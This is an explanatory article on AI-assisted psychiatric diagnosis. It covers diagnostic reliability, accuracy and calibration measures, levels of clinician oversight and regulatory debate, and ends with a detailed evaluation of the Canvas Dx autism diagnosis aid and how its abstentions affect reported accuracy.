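# AI-Assisted Psychiatric Diagnosis: Safety, Clinician Oversight and the Conditions for Clinical Use

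## How psychiatric diagnosis works and how a diagnostic tool is scored

AI-assisted psychiatric diagnosis is the use of software to suggest whether a person has a mental disorder, and which one. The software may use questionnaires, home videos, voice recordings, medical records or a conversation with the patient. Developers usually present it as clinical decision support, meaning that it gives a health professional information or recommendations and the professional makes the decision.

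A primary care patient might answer a diagnostic tool's questions on a tablet in the waiting room, and the doctor might then receive a report that the patient probably has major depression. How much the doctor should trust that result depends on what major depression is, how consistently clinicians recognise it, and how the tool's makers measured its accuracy.

### What a diagnosis requires

Two manuals supply most of the definitions used in psychiatric diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current version is the DSM-5-TR. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, whose eleventh revision, the ICD-11, took effect in January 2022.

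Under DSM-5-TR, a person having a major depressive episode must have had at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from how they were before, according to UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), a reprint from a reference work for doctors. At least one of the symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven concern appetite or weight, sleep, slowed or agitated movement, energy, guilt or worthlessness, concentration, and thoughts of death. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and neither a substance nor another medical condition may account for them.

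These rules cover a wide range of patients. The first criterion allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people can both qualify with only one symptom in common.

The ICD-11 requires five of ten symptoms, again over two weeks and with low mood or loss of interest among them. Härter and Schneider (2025), in *Affective disorders*, explain that it relies less on counting symptoms than its predecessor did and more on the clinician's assessment of severity and impairment. The psychiatrist Parker (2025), in *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, objects that this leaves the boundary with ordinary unhappiness to subjective judgement. A person who feels sad, has less sexual desire, cannot make decisions, oversleeps and has gained weight could meet the symptom requirement, while someone who became suicidal and incapacitated four days before the appointment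 could not, because two weeks have not passed.

To apply either manual, the doctor has to interview the patient to establish which symptoms are present, how long they have lasted and how they have affected the patient's work and family life. The patient's history matters as much as the current symptoms, because a past manic episode changes the diagnosis from major depression to bipolar disorder even if the current symptoms are identical. The doctor also asks about alcohol, drugs and medicines, and may order a blood test, since an underactive thyroid can cause low mood and fatigue. A questionnaire on a tablet may cover the symptom list well but miss most of the other information.

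A blood test can point to a thyroid problem, but no blood test or brain scan in routine use can confirm depression or most other psychiatric diagnoses, because the manuals define them by symptoms, course and consequences. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the DSM-5 in describing a mental disorder as a clinically significant disturbance of cognition, emotional regulation or behaviour, associated with significant distress or disability. A laboratory cannot measure whether a disturbance is clinically significant. Two psychiatrists who disagree about a patient can interview the patient again, speak to relatives, wait to see how the illness develops or ask a colleague, but the result is still a clinical judgement.

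Diagnostic tools are difficult to test in psychiatry because the reference standard, the diagnosis against which a tool is scored, nearly always comes from a clinician.

### How often clinicians agree

Researchers measure the consistency of diagnosis by having two clinicians assess the same patients independently. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who guessed at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

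kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One labels 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance would produce (0.30 × 0.45) + (0.70 × 0.55) = 52% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A variant, the intraclass kappa, assumes that both raters share one underlying rate of positive diagnoses, and is 0.68 in this example.

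The best-known figures for agreement between clinicians in psychiatry come from the field trials that preceded the DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reported them as intraclass kappas. At eleven academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The pooled kappa was 0.28 for major depressive disorder in adults (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder and 0.69 for autism spectrum disorder in children. Results also varied by site, with kappas for major depression ranging from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 in Los Angeles.

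At the Houston site, the kappa for major depression was 0.25, and clinicians diagnosed it in about 36% of patients. Those figures imply that when one clinician diagnosed major depression, the other agreed in only about 52% of cases. For PTSD at the same site, the other clinician agreed in about 82% of cases.

Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over depression to comorbidity, the presence of several disorders in one person. Suppose a veteran has symptoms of PTSD, depression, anxiety and heavy drinking. One clinician records four diagnoses, while another records only PTSD because they think it explains all the symptoms. They agree only on PTSD. This explanation fits the Houston data, where only a minority of patients had a single disorder. The number of ways to meet a definition seems to matter less. Reed, in *Development and Innovation in the ICD-11 Chapter*, cites a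 calculation that 636,120 combinations of symptoms satisfy the DSM-5 criteria for PTSD, yet PTSD was among the most reliable diagnoses in the trials.

Researchers dispute whether agreement has improved since the 1970s. The trials for the DSM-III, published in 1980, gave an overall kappa of 0.72, but many of their diagnostic groups had fewer than six patients, and for a third of the patients both clinicians rated the same interview. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has also become less strict. Leading researchers in the 1970s accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 team called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Even the kappa for PTSD does not meet the older standard.

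In the newest study, Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to each diagnose two of nine written cases, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Agreement beyond chance was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for many raters, and two doctors given the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Years of experience made no significant difference. Doctors diagnosing the same case read the same text, so differences in interviewing cannot explain the result. The mistakes also followed a pattern. In one case that the researchers had written to depict schizophrenia, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% diagnosed schizophrenia.

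The depression case in that study went much better, with 88% of doctors choosing the intended diagnosis. The contrast with the kappa of 0.28 in the field trials reflects the material. An expert had selected and ordered the information needed to diagnose the written case, while patients in the field trials arrived with several problems at once. Clinic studies of the ICD-11 fall between written cases and the field trials in difficulty. Reed reports kappas from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder, but both clinicians relied on the same clinical information, which makes agreement easier than it is with two separate interviews. A tool that does well on written cases has also passed an easier test than diagnosing patients in a clinic.

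Weak agreement between clinicians directly lowers a tool's measured accuracy. If a tool reproduced one Houston clinician's judgement of every patient and was scored against the second clinician, it would detect about 52% of the people the second clinician considers depressed and clear about 73% of the others. It would look poor even though it performed exactly as well as a specialist. So when developers report 90% accuracy for depression, the first thing to check is the reference standard. They may have compared severely ill patients with healthy volunteers and left out the doubtful cases. They may also have used a structured interview, in which a trained clinician asks fixed questions, or substituted scores on a self-report scale for a diagnosis.

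A structured interview or a panel of several clinicians gives a more consistent reference diagnosis than one routine appointment, so it is the better choice for a study. Neither guarantees that the diagnostic category is valid. Regier and colleagues illustrate this with fever, since clinicians can agree reliably on who has one even though the patients have many different diseases. High accuracy for a psychiatric diagnostic tool therefore means close agreement with a particular way of making the diagnosis.

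### The measures of accuracy

Once a study has a reference standard, every patient falls into one of four groups: ill and flagged by the tool, ill and missed, well and flagged, or well and cleared. The usual measures of the tool's accuracy are ratios calculated from the number of patients in each group.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Both are defined by whether the patient has the condition, which the doctor does not yet know. When the tool flags a patient, the doctor needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. When the tool clears a patient, the doctor needs the negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared people who do not have it. Both predictive values depend on how common the condition is among the patients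 who use the tool.

Suppose 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic and 1,000 in a primary care practice use a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Half of the specialist clinic patients have major depression, compared with 8% of the primary care patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic (50% ill) | Primary care (8% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 64 |
| Ill and missed | 100 | 16 |
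| Well and flagged | 100 | 184 |
| Well and cleared | 400 | 736 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 26% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 98% |

In primary care the tool raises 248 alarms, and 184 of them are false. The software has not changed, but most alarms are now false because 920 of the 1,000 patients are well and only 80 are ill. For the doctor in the opening case, the report raises the probability of depression from 8% to 26%, which is enough to justify a careful interview but far too low to call depression probable. A doctor who prescribed based on the report alone would be wrong about three times out of four.

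Most tools compute a score and flag everyone above a threshold, so their makers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If a higher threshold raised specificity to 95% and lowered sensitivity to 60%, the practice would see 48 true alarms and 46 false ones, a positive predictive value of 51%. It would also miss 32 depressed patients instead of 16. The better threshold depends on how the practice responds to a flag. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a ten-minute conversation, but it does more if it leads to medication or a lasting entry in the patient's record.

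Single-number summaries hide this choice. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is misleading when a condition is uncommon. A program that found the condition in nobody would be right for 92% of patients in the practice. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this and gives the same program 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

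The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes a tool's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Morgado (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* that models using national registers and genetic data have reached 0.71 to 0.82 for several major disorders. However, clinicians assess individual patients rather than pick the ill one from a pair, and they cannot tell from an AUC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold they use.

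The AUC also does not show whether the tool's probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 70% probability, about 70% have the condition. If every probability from that tool were halved, its AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change, but the probabilities would all be too low. A tool built in the specialist clinic of the example would give the primary care doctor a probability of 80% when the correct figure was 26%, unless someone had corrected its probabilities for the new population.

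Developers often don't assess calibration. Morgado cites a review of psychiatric models based on brain imaging in which none of the studies had assessed it. A doctor who reads "probably" in a report from such a model has no evidence of what probability the word represents.

The report on the doctor's screen comes late in a longer process, and errors can enter at any step. The process starts with what the patient said, typed or did, and with the diagnoses the developers used to build the tool. A model turns these data into a suggestion, and a clinician reviews it before it affects the patient's care, an arrangement called a clinician in the loop. Regulators determine what evidence the maker must produce and what uses it may advertise. Once the tool is in service, the clinic has to monitor whether it still performs as it did in the studies.

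## What role the tool plays: from note-taking to diagnosing alone

The effect of a software error depends on how much of the assessment a clinic hands to the software. A program may only write up a psychiatrist's interview, or it may question the patient, name a disorder and deliver the result with no clinician involved.

### Six roles

Suppose a woman sees her doctor because she has felt low for two months. Some years ago she spent ten days hardly sleeping, talking fast and spending her savings. Those ten days suggest a past manic episode, and so bipolar disorder, but she does not think of them as an illness and may not mention them.

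Note-taking is the most common use of AI in psychiatry. More than 2,000 psychiatrists answered the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026). Most did not use AI in their practice, and 26% used it for clinical notes. When AI only takes notes, the doctor still hears everything the woman says and can restore the ten days if the draft omits them. If the doctor signs without reading closely, the next clinician to open the record cannot tell that anything is missing. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* therefore treats generated summaries as drafts that someone must check for omitted risks, overstated diagnoses and unsupported content. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins have used transcription tools for more than a year. Roy Adams, who is studying how the tools affect the recording of symptoms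 there, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) that there is no evidence for assuming they improve care or leave it unchanged.

The next role is gathering the history before the visit. The woman answers the software's questions at home, and the doctor receives a summary. The doctor still meets her, but if the summary does not mention mania, the doctor cannot tell from it whether she denied it or was never asked.

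A screening tool sorts patients into those who need a closer look and those who do not. It would probably flag this woman for depression, and a doctor would then interview her. Its errors go unnoticed when it clears someone who is ill. The primary care tool in the earlier example cleared 16 depressed patients, and the doctor would have no particular reason to look at any of them again.

Other tools list several possible diagnoses. The doctor can check each one against the patient, but a list of major depression, dysthymic disorder and an underactive thyroid looks thorough even though it leaves out bipolar disorder. If the tool names a single diagnosis, the doctor is also not prompted to compare alternatives. A result of "major depression" does not show whether bipolar disorder was almost as likely or whether the patient has two disorders at once.

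When software diagnoses without a clinician, nobody else sees the woman to ask what the program missed or order the thyroid test. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) finds no medical system that is fully autonomous yet, meaning one that runs the whole process from data to follow-up with minimal oversight. Even so, some patients already use AI to find a diagnosis, according to a survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists described in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Over three-quarters of the psychologists said their patients were discussing AI in therapy.

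### Who approves, who supervises, and who is missing

Any of these roles can come with more or less oversight. A clinician "in the loop" approves every output. A clinician "on the loop" supervises, and the output takes effect unless they step in. For example, a screening program might accept or decline referrals by itself while a psychiatrist watches a dashboard. With the clinician "off the loop", the software acts and the clinician hears about it afterwards, if at all.

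Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the software is. A clinic can require strict approval for a very capable model or let a crude questionnaire run unsupervised. They rank the user's five roles, in order of the software's growing autonomy, as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A clinician who only approves finished reports does much less of the assessment than one who interviews the patient and consults the software on a particular point, even though developers present having a clinician in the loop as the cautious arrangement.

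In November 2025 Andrew Trister, chief medical and scientific officer of the health technology company Verily, suggested to the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee that health software be graded the way the car industry grades self-driving. Carmakers use six levels, from no automation (level 0) to a car that drives itself everywhere (level 5). Trister's slides had clinicians in the loop at one end and "Level 5" autonomy at the other (*Best practices and lessons learned from other fields of AI*, 2025). He reasoned that people need a common vocabulary before they can agree on tests, guardrails and safety standards (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). The committee thought a shared taxonomy would be an important first step (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

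Defining the levels may be harder than agreeing to use them, because published scales differ. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) puts software at level 1 if it makes recommendations while a human makes all the decisions. *BehaviorSFT* (2025) puts suggesting possible diagnoses at level 3, "conditional automation". A clinic that knew only a product's level could badly misjudge what it does. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in medicine, proposes reporting four things separately: what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable.

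The comparison with cars is also limited because a driver who takes over can see the road, while a psychiatrist who takes over after a program has questioned the patient has only the program's account of the interview. Getting more information requires the transcript, if the clinic has kept it, or a second interview.

Even a strict approval rule can become a formality. At the same meeting, Chase Chick, who runs Gray Sky AI, argued that the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician. Dr Liran asked how to stop companies from satisfying such a rule with too few staff. Chick replied that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be held accountable when they cannot meet their responsibilities.

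Liran's question matters because a psychiatrist whose company gives them 200 assessments to approve in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, while a psychiatric intake interview can take several hours. Chick's staffing requirement addresses this directly, but his second remedy could punish clinicians who have no say in how many cases they receive. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) took the opposite approach in an October letter to the FDA, asking that liability shift from clinicians and health systems to developers.

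### Supporting clinicians or replacing their tasks

The American Psychiatric Association wants AI to support a psychiatrist's judgement, not replace it. In a second letter to the FDA in November, it said that psychiatric decisions require empathy, context and individual judgement, and that clinicians must be able to question or override what the software produces (American Psychiatric Association, 2025). In its October letter, the association accepted that AI may widen access by reducing paperwork and helping with decisions.

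Other professional bodies hold similar views. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) calls for regulation to prevent automated systems from overriding clinical judgement or withholding care that children need. The German psychiatric society, the DGPPN, expects AI to improve diagnosis if the systems are safe, effective and made for people with mental illness, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Psychiater setzen sich für Standards beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz ein* (2026). Individual psychiatrists are more divided. In the American survey, 40% thought AI-assisted therapy and treatment riskier than traditional methods, while 38% thought it would make professionals more effective.

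Ruan, Hu and ShangGuan (2026), in *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, make the fullest case for augmentation. In their plan, software would condense a depressed patient's records, laboratory results and questionnaires into a brief. The clinician would read it, then spend the whole session with the patient, and would keep final authority and accountability. They recognise that checking the brief could become a burden. This is the main difficulty with the plan, because the clinician has to check the brief to protect the patient, and checking uses up some of the time the brief is meant to save.

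In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, the psychiatrist Christoph Correll (2026) wants "task replacing, not people replacing", starting with the repetitive questions that wear clinicians out. Patients would talk to an avatar at home about past admissions and medicines, correct the resulting summary and send it ahead. The software would flag inconsistent answers as a sign that the clinician should conduct the full interview. A decision support system could then suggest a diagnosis and treatment, but if it lacked information, it would have to ask the clinician questions instead of making a recommendation. Correll has a stake in this approach because he is chief medical officer of MedLink Global, which is developing such a system, as *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (2026) discloses.

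Correll's scheme saves time partly by skipping subjects. If a patient has reported no trauma or substance use, the clinician may not need to ask about them. But if a man hides his drinking from the avatar, perhaps because his wife is in the room, his answers are still consistent. They don't trigger the full interview, and they give the clinician a reason not to ask about alcohol.

### Whether gathering information is already diagnosis

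Correll's division works only if a clinic can separate taking a history from judging it. PhippsBot, a tool in development at Johns Hopkins, is a useful test of this because its makers have tightly limited its role. New patients will answer its questions by text chat, and it will write a report for the psychiatrist to read before the intake interview. Jacob Taylor, one of the psychiatrists developing it, says it is "not making decisions" and does not give advice or prescribe. He hopes shorter interviews will let the department see more new patients.

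Taylor also explains that intake takes so long because patients misunderstand questions or contradict what they said 15 minutes earlier, and the psychiatrist has to probe. PhippsBot would take over some of that probing. But to choose which answer to probe, an interviewer needs some idea of what might be wrong. If the woman with low mood mentions that she once emptied her savings, a psychiatrist who suspects mania will ask how she was sleeping at the time. A program that asks about her sadness instead will collect more evidence of depression. Readers of the two reports would then lean towards different diagnoses, even though neither interviewer had made one.

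The selection of facts can greatly affect whether doctors agree on a diagnosis. Doctors agreed on depression far more readily in Boberg and colleagues' written case, where an expert had chosen the facts, than in the DSM-5 field trials, where each clinician interviewed the patient. Psychiatrists who read the same PhippsBot report might also agree with one another even when it omits the decisive fact, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

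Choosing what to ask therefore shapes the diagnosis, but does not settle it as long as the psychiatrist still interviews the patient. Nobody yet knows how large this effect will be with PhippsBot. The effect would be easier to detect if the report listed which subjects the program had and had not covered, and if the psychiatrist could read the patient's original answers.

### The cost of insisting on a clinician

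A rule that every assessment needs a clinician disadvantages people who cannot get an appointment. Half of those who need mental health care do not get it, according to Trister's slides. One patient in *Perceptions and insights*, a study of an AI-assisted triage system at a hospital outpatient service, had been unable to reach a psychiatrist through a family doctor. For such a patient, the realistic alternative to the software may be no assessment. The screening tool in the primary care example found most of the depressed patients. If nobody else would have asked them about their symptoms, and no clinician is available to sign off as the rule requires, the practice finds none of them.

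Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who developed a therapy chatbot, made a related argument to the FDA's committee, cautioning against expecting perfection. He compared mental health tools to self-driving cars, for which human performance is the benchmark. He also asked for human oversight and was not calling for diagnosis without clinicians. But his benchmark is easier to meet in psychiatry than in much of medicine, because clinicians so often disagree about depression that a tool does not have to be very accurate to match them.

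But a fair comparison with clinicians would count more than matching diagnoses. It would also include what a clinician may discover by interviewing the patient, such as drinking, thyroid disease or a suicidal plan. A fault in a widely used program also affects everyone who uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients. And a diagnosis helps only if treatment follows. Another patient in the triage study wanted "access to somebody who can diagnose and prescribe medications".

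The benchmark can also shift once a tool is in use. The tool should be compared with no assessment when patients would otherwise go unassessed, but with a psychiatrist if an insurer then offers it to people who could have seen one. Members of the FDA's committee feared a version of this, in which underserved patients receive care from bots while others receive it from humans.

*Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* proposes a middle position in which a clinician or care coordinator stays responsible for the patient and for any decision with clinical consequences, but not every validated tool needs direct supervision. Doctors already prescribe Rejoyn, a fixed-protocol app for symptoms of depression, which patients use largely unmonitored. Open-ended generative tools would be used within a relationship that a clinician manages, for instance while the patient is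 on a waiting list. Applied to diagnosis, this would let software assess waiting patients and move urgent cases forward, with a clinician making the diagnosis later. Many patients might accept that. Participants in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* were open to AI for intake and triage but wanted humans to supervise final decisions. The approach works only where a clinician is eventually available, so it does not solve the most severe shortages.

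### When "decision support" describes the practice

A maker can call its product "decision support" even if the clinician only signs off on its output. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues that governance should set minimum conditions for meaningful human control, not just require a human in the loop. In psychiatric diagnosis, the most important conditions are that the clinician has time, competence, access to the evidence and authority to disagree.

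Even when the summary looks complete, the clinician needs time to ask questions that could overturn the suggestion, such as whether the woman with low mood has ever had a manic episode. The clinician also needs to know enough psychiatry to recognise a wrong answer, which may be difficult for a family doctor who relies on a program because no psychiatrist is available. Clinicians must also know enough about the tool to see where it tends to fail, but 80% of psychiatrists in the American survey were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI.

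Access to the evidence means being able to read or hear what the patient said. A reviewer who has only the program's summary can check whether the conclusion follows from it, but not whether the summary is accurate. Authority means that the clinician can reject a suggestion without a manager's permission and without losing payment for the visit. The American Psychiatric Association proposes tracking how often clinicians override a tool. A rate close to zero could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. To find out which, the clinic would have to ask a second clinician to reassess some of the approved cases without seeing the tool's output.

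## Tools that classify questionnaires, video and voice

Some tools that name a diagnosis are classifiers, programs that sort patients into categories their developers fixed in advance. A classifier for autism can label a child as having autism or not having it, but it cannot identify the child as hard of hearing because its developers gave it no such category.

Developers build a classifier from data on past patients whose diagnoses they know. They turn each patient's information into numbers, called features, and attach the known diagnosis, called the label. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that connects features to labels, and the rule gives each new patient a score. Thresholds turn the score into an answer.

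### From a parent's answers to a result

Canvas Dx, made by the US company Cognoa, helps doctors diagnose autism in children from 18 months to six years old whose parents or doctors are worried about their development. The FDA authorised it in June 2021 as the Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid.

The device tested in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) uses answers from three people, none of whom sees the others' answers. Suppose a mother is worried about her three-year-old son, who says few words and rarely looks at people. She answers 18 questions on her phone, which takes about five minutes, and uploads two short videos of him playing at home. His doctor sees him and answers another 13 questions. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers 33 more.

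Human analysts, rather than the software, assess the video. In Cognoa's main study, the analysts needed at least a master's degree and five years of experience with autistic children. A clinic that uses the tool therefore relies on the judgement of people it never meets, as well as on an algorithm.

The features are the 64 answers, which cover behaviours such as eye contact, pretend play, repetitive movements and smiling back at people. The developers chose them partly using earlier research into which questions best predict autism. One early study, *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism* (Wall, Dally and colleagues, 2012), analysed a 93-question interview with parents that often takes two and a half hours. Seven of the questions were enough to classify 966 people with 99.9% accuracy. But 891 of them had autism, so a program that called everyone autistic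 would have scored 92%. The result justified trying a shorter questionnaire, though with only 75 people in the comparison group, it was weak evidence that one could tell autism from other developmental problems.

For labels, Cognoa used the records of thousands of children whom clinicians had assessed with standardised tools. Its algorithm, gradient-boosted decision trees, looked for patterns in the answers that separated the children with autism from the others. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the child makes eye contact and, if not, whether he points at things to share them. One tree makes many mistakes. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain:

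new score = previous score + (learning rate × output of the new tree)

The learning rate is a small number that limits how much each tree counts. An early tree might raise the score of every child who avoids eye contact, including shy children with a language delay. A later tree could lower the score again for those who play pretend games with other children.

The boy's final score lies between 1 and 6, and the software compares it with two thresholds, according to the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*. A score above the upper threshold produces "positive for ASD" (autism spectrum disorder), and a score below the lower one produces "negative". If the score falls between them, the software abstains, and the doctor receives "no result", labelled "indeterminate" in later versions.

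Cognoa set the thresholds after agreeing with the FDA that the positive predictive value had to exceed 65% and the negative predictive value had to exceed 85%. The company also had to measure how many children received no result, but the study's stated objectives set no upper limit on that number.

### The main study, counting every child

Megerian and colleagues tested the tool at 14 sites in six US states in 2019 and 2020. They enrolled 711 children, but only 425 completed both the tool's questions and a specialist assessment, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the sites. They excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, blindness, a history of neglect or a known genetic condition such as fragile X syndrome, and the FDA warns in its summary that results may be unreliable for these children. Autism is more common than usual in several of these groups, so the exclusions matter to clinics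 that see many such children.

A specialist at each site examined the child without knowing the tool's result. A second specialist read the medical history and watched a video of part of the examination, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 21% of the children. The third sided with the second slightly more often than with the first, so for about one child in eight the reference diagnosis differs from that of the only specialist who met the child.

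The specialists diagnosed autism in 122 of the 425 children.

| Tool's result | Children with autism | Children without autism |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
| No result | 58 | 232 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 |
| Total | 122 | 303 |

The tool gave a definite result for 135 children, or 31.8%. Within that group its sensitivity was 98.4% (63 of 64) and its specificity 78.9% (56 of 71). The positive predictive value was 80.8% and the negative predictive value 98.3%.

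These percentages leave out the 290 children who received no result. When they are included, the tool correctly identified 63 of the 122 children with autism (52%) and correctly ruled out autism in 56 of the 303 without it (18%). If the boy in the example has autism, he has about an even chance of getting a positive result, although the reported sensitivity is 98%.

Megerian and colleagues report the same two figures, 51.6% and 18.5%, but describe them as the tool's sensitivity and specificity if it had to answer for every child. This is wrong because it counts every missing answer as an error, which makes abstention look more protective than it is. A tool forced to answer would get some of the 290 unanswered cases right. Even deciding them by coin toss would have raised sensitivity to about 75% and specificity to about 57%.

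All 15 children with false positive results had another developmental condition. In a third of these cases, one of the specialists had judged that the child met the criteria for autism, so with a different panel some of the false positives might have counted as correct results.

Results for girls were less reassuring than the overall figures. Of the 20 girls who tested positive, 12 had autism, compared with 51 of 58 boys. Megerian and colleagues concluded that performance did not differ between the sexes because the confidence intervals overlapped, but two proportions can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test, which compares the proportions directly, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The researchers looked at many subgroups, so chance could still explain the gap, and a larger study would be needed to tell whether it is real.

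### What abstention costs, and whom

When a tool can abstain, moving its two thresholds further apart lowers both coverage, the share of patients who get a definite answer, and the error rate among those answers. In the main study, coverage was 32%, and 16 of the 135 definite answers (12%) were wrong. A developer could raise the reported accuracy by having the tool answer only the most obvious cases, so accuracy figures for a tool that abstains mean little unless coverage is reported with them.

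There is a good argument for letting a tool abstain, because a wrong "negative" could delay an autistic child's therapy by years. Only one child in the study received one. Megerian and colleagues also argue that the tool abstains when a child's condition is complex, which is when a family doctor should seek help anyway. They point out that 91% of the children with no result had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder, but the figure was the same for all the children in the study. The specialists' confidence in their diagnoses does not support the argument much better. They were completely certain of the diagnosis for 71% of the autistic children who tested positive and 64% of those who received no result, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool may be abstaining on children whom its 64 questions describe poorly, rather than on children whom specialists find difficult to diagnose.

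Doctors can also misread "no result" as a sign that a child does not have autism. Of the 290 children who received no result, 58 (20%) had autism, compared with 29% in the whole study.

When the tool gives no result, families bear most of the burden. The FDA recommends further standardised testing for these children, which usually means the specialist assessment that the tool was supposed to spare them. Megerian and colleagues put the wait for one at up to 18 months. In its decision summary, the FDA is optimistic about the 58 autistic children who got no result, reasoning that this may prompt testing and referral sooner. In its public announcement, however, the FDA listed the absence of a result among the ways the tool could lead to a missed or late diagnosis. Both outcomes are possible, depending on when the doctor refers the child. If the doctor does so as soon as a parent raises a concern,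 the tool does the family little harm. If the doctor waits for the result, the child joins the queue later than they would have without the software.

If children with definite results no longer needed a specialist, other families would wait less time to see one. That depends on schools, insurers and therapists accepting a family doctor's diagnosis without asking a specialist to repeat the assessment.

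### Canvas Dx in ordinary clinics

Two smaller studies examined the tool in clinical practice. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) studied 80 children seen by seven primary care doctors trained in diagnosing autism. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) followed 28 children at a hospital's developmental clinic in Washington, DC.

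| | Main study | Primary care (Sohl and colleagues) | Hospital clinic (Resnik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 425 | 80 | 28 |
| Share with autism | 29% | 60% | 68% |
| Definite result | 32% | 53% | 79% |
| Autistic children correctly positive | 63 of 122 (52%) | 40 of 48 (83%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Other children correctly cleared | 56 of 303 (18%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

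Coverage was much better than in the main study, probably for two reasons. Autism was more common in both clinics, and Megerian and colleagues had predicted fewer abstentions in such settings. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that Cognoa also adjusted its thresholds in 2023 to produce more definite results, and the hospital clinic used the tool after that change. Cognoa can now make further adjustments under a plan that the FDA (2025) approved in advance, so a clinic needs to know which version a published figure describes.

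The tool was better at confirming autism than at ruling it out. In primary care, it ruled out autism in only two of the 32 children who did not have it, and the doctors had to assess the other 30 themselves. It would have been almost no help to a practice that wanted to reassure worried parents quickly.

Sohl and colleagues report that every definite result from the tool agreed with the doctor's final diagnosis. This 100% agreement does not measure accuracy in the way the main study did, because the doctors saw the tool's result before deciding and could simply have followed it. They had also answered one of the tool's three questionnaires, so its result partly reflected their own impressions.

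The same study, sponsored by Cognoa, reports an average of 39 days from enrolment to diagnosis, while typical waits at nearby specialist centres were 180 to 264 days. It did not include a comparison group assessed by the same doctors without Canvas Dx. These doctors had already learned to diagnose autism with another observational test, so much of the time saved may come from keeping children in primary care. The tool's questionnaire took the doctors about six minutes, compared with 20 for the earlier test, but only three of the seven doctors agreed that the tool saved time overall.

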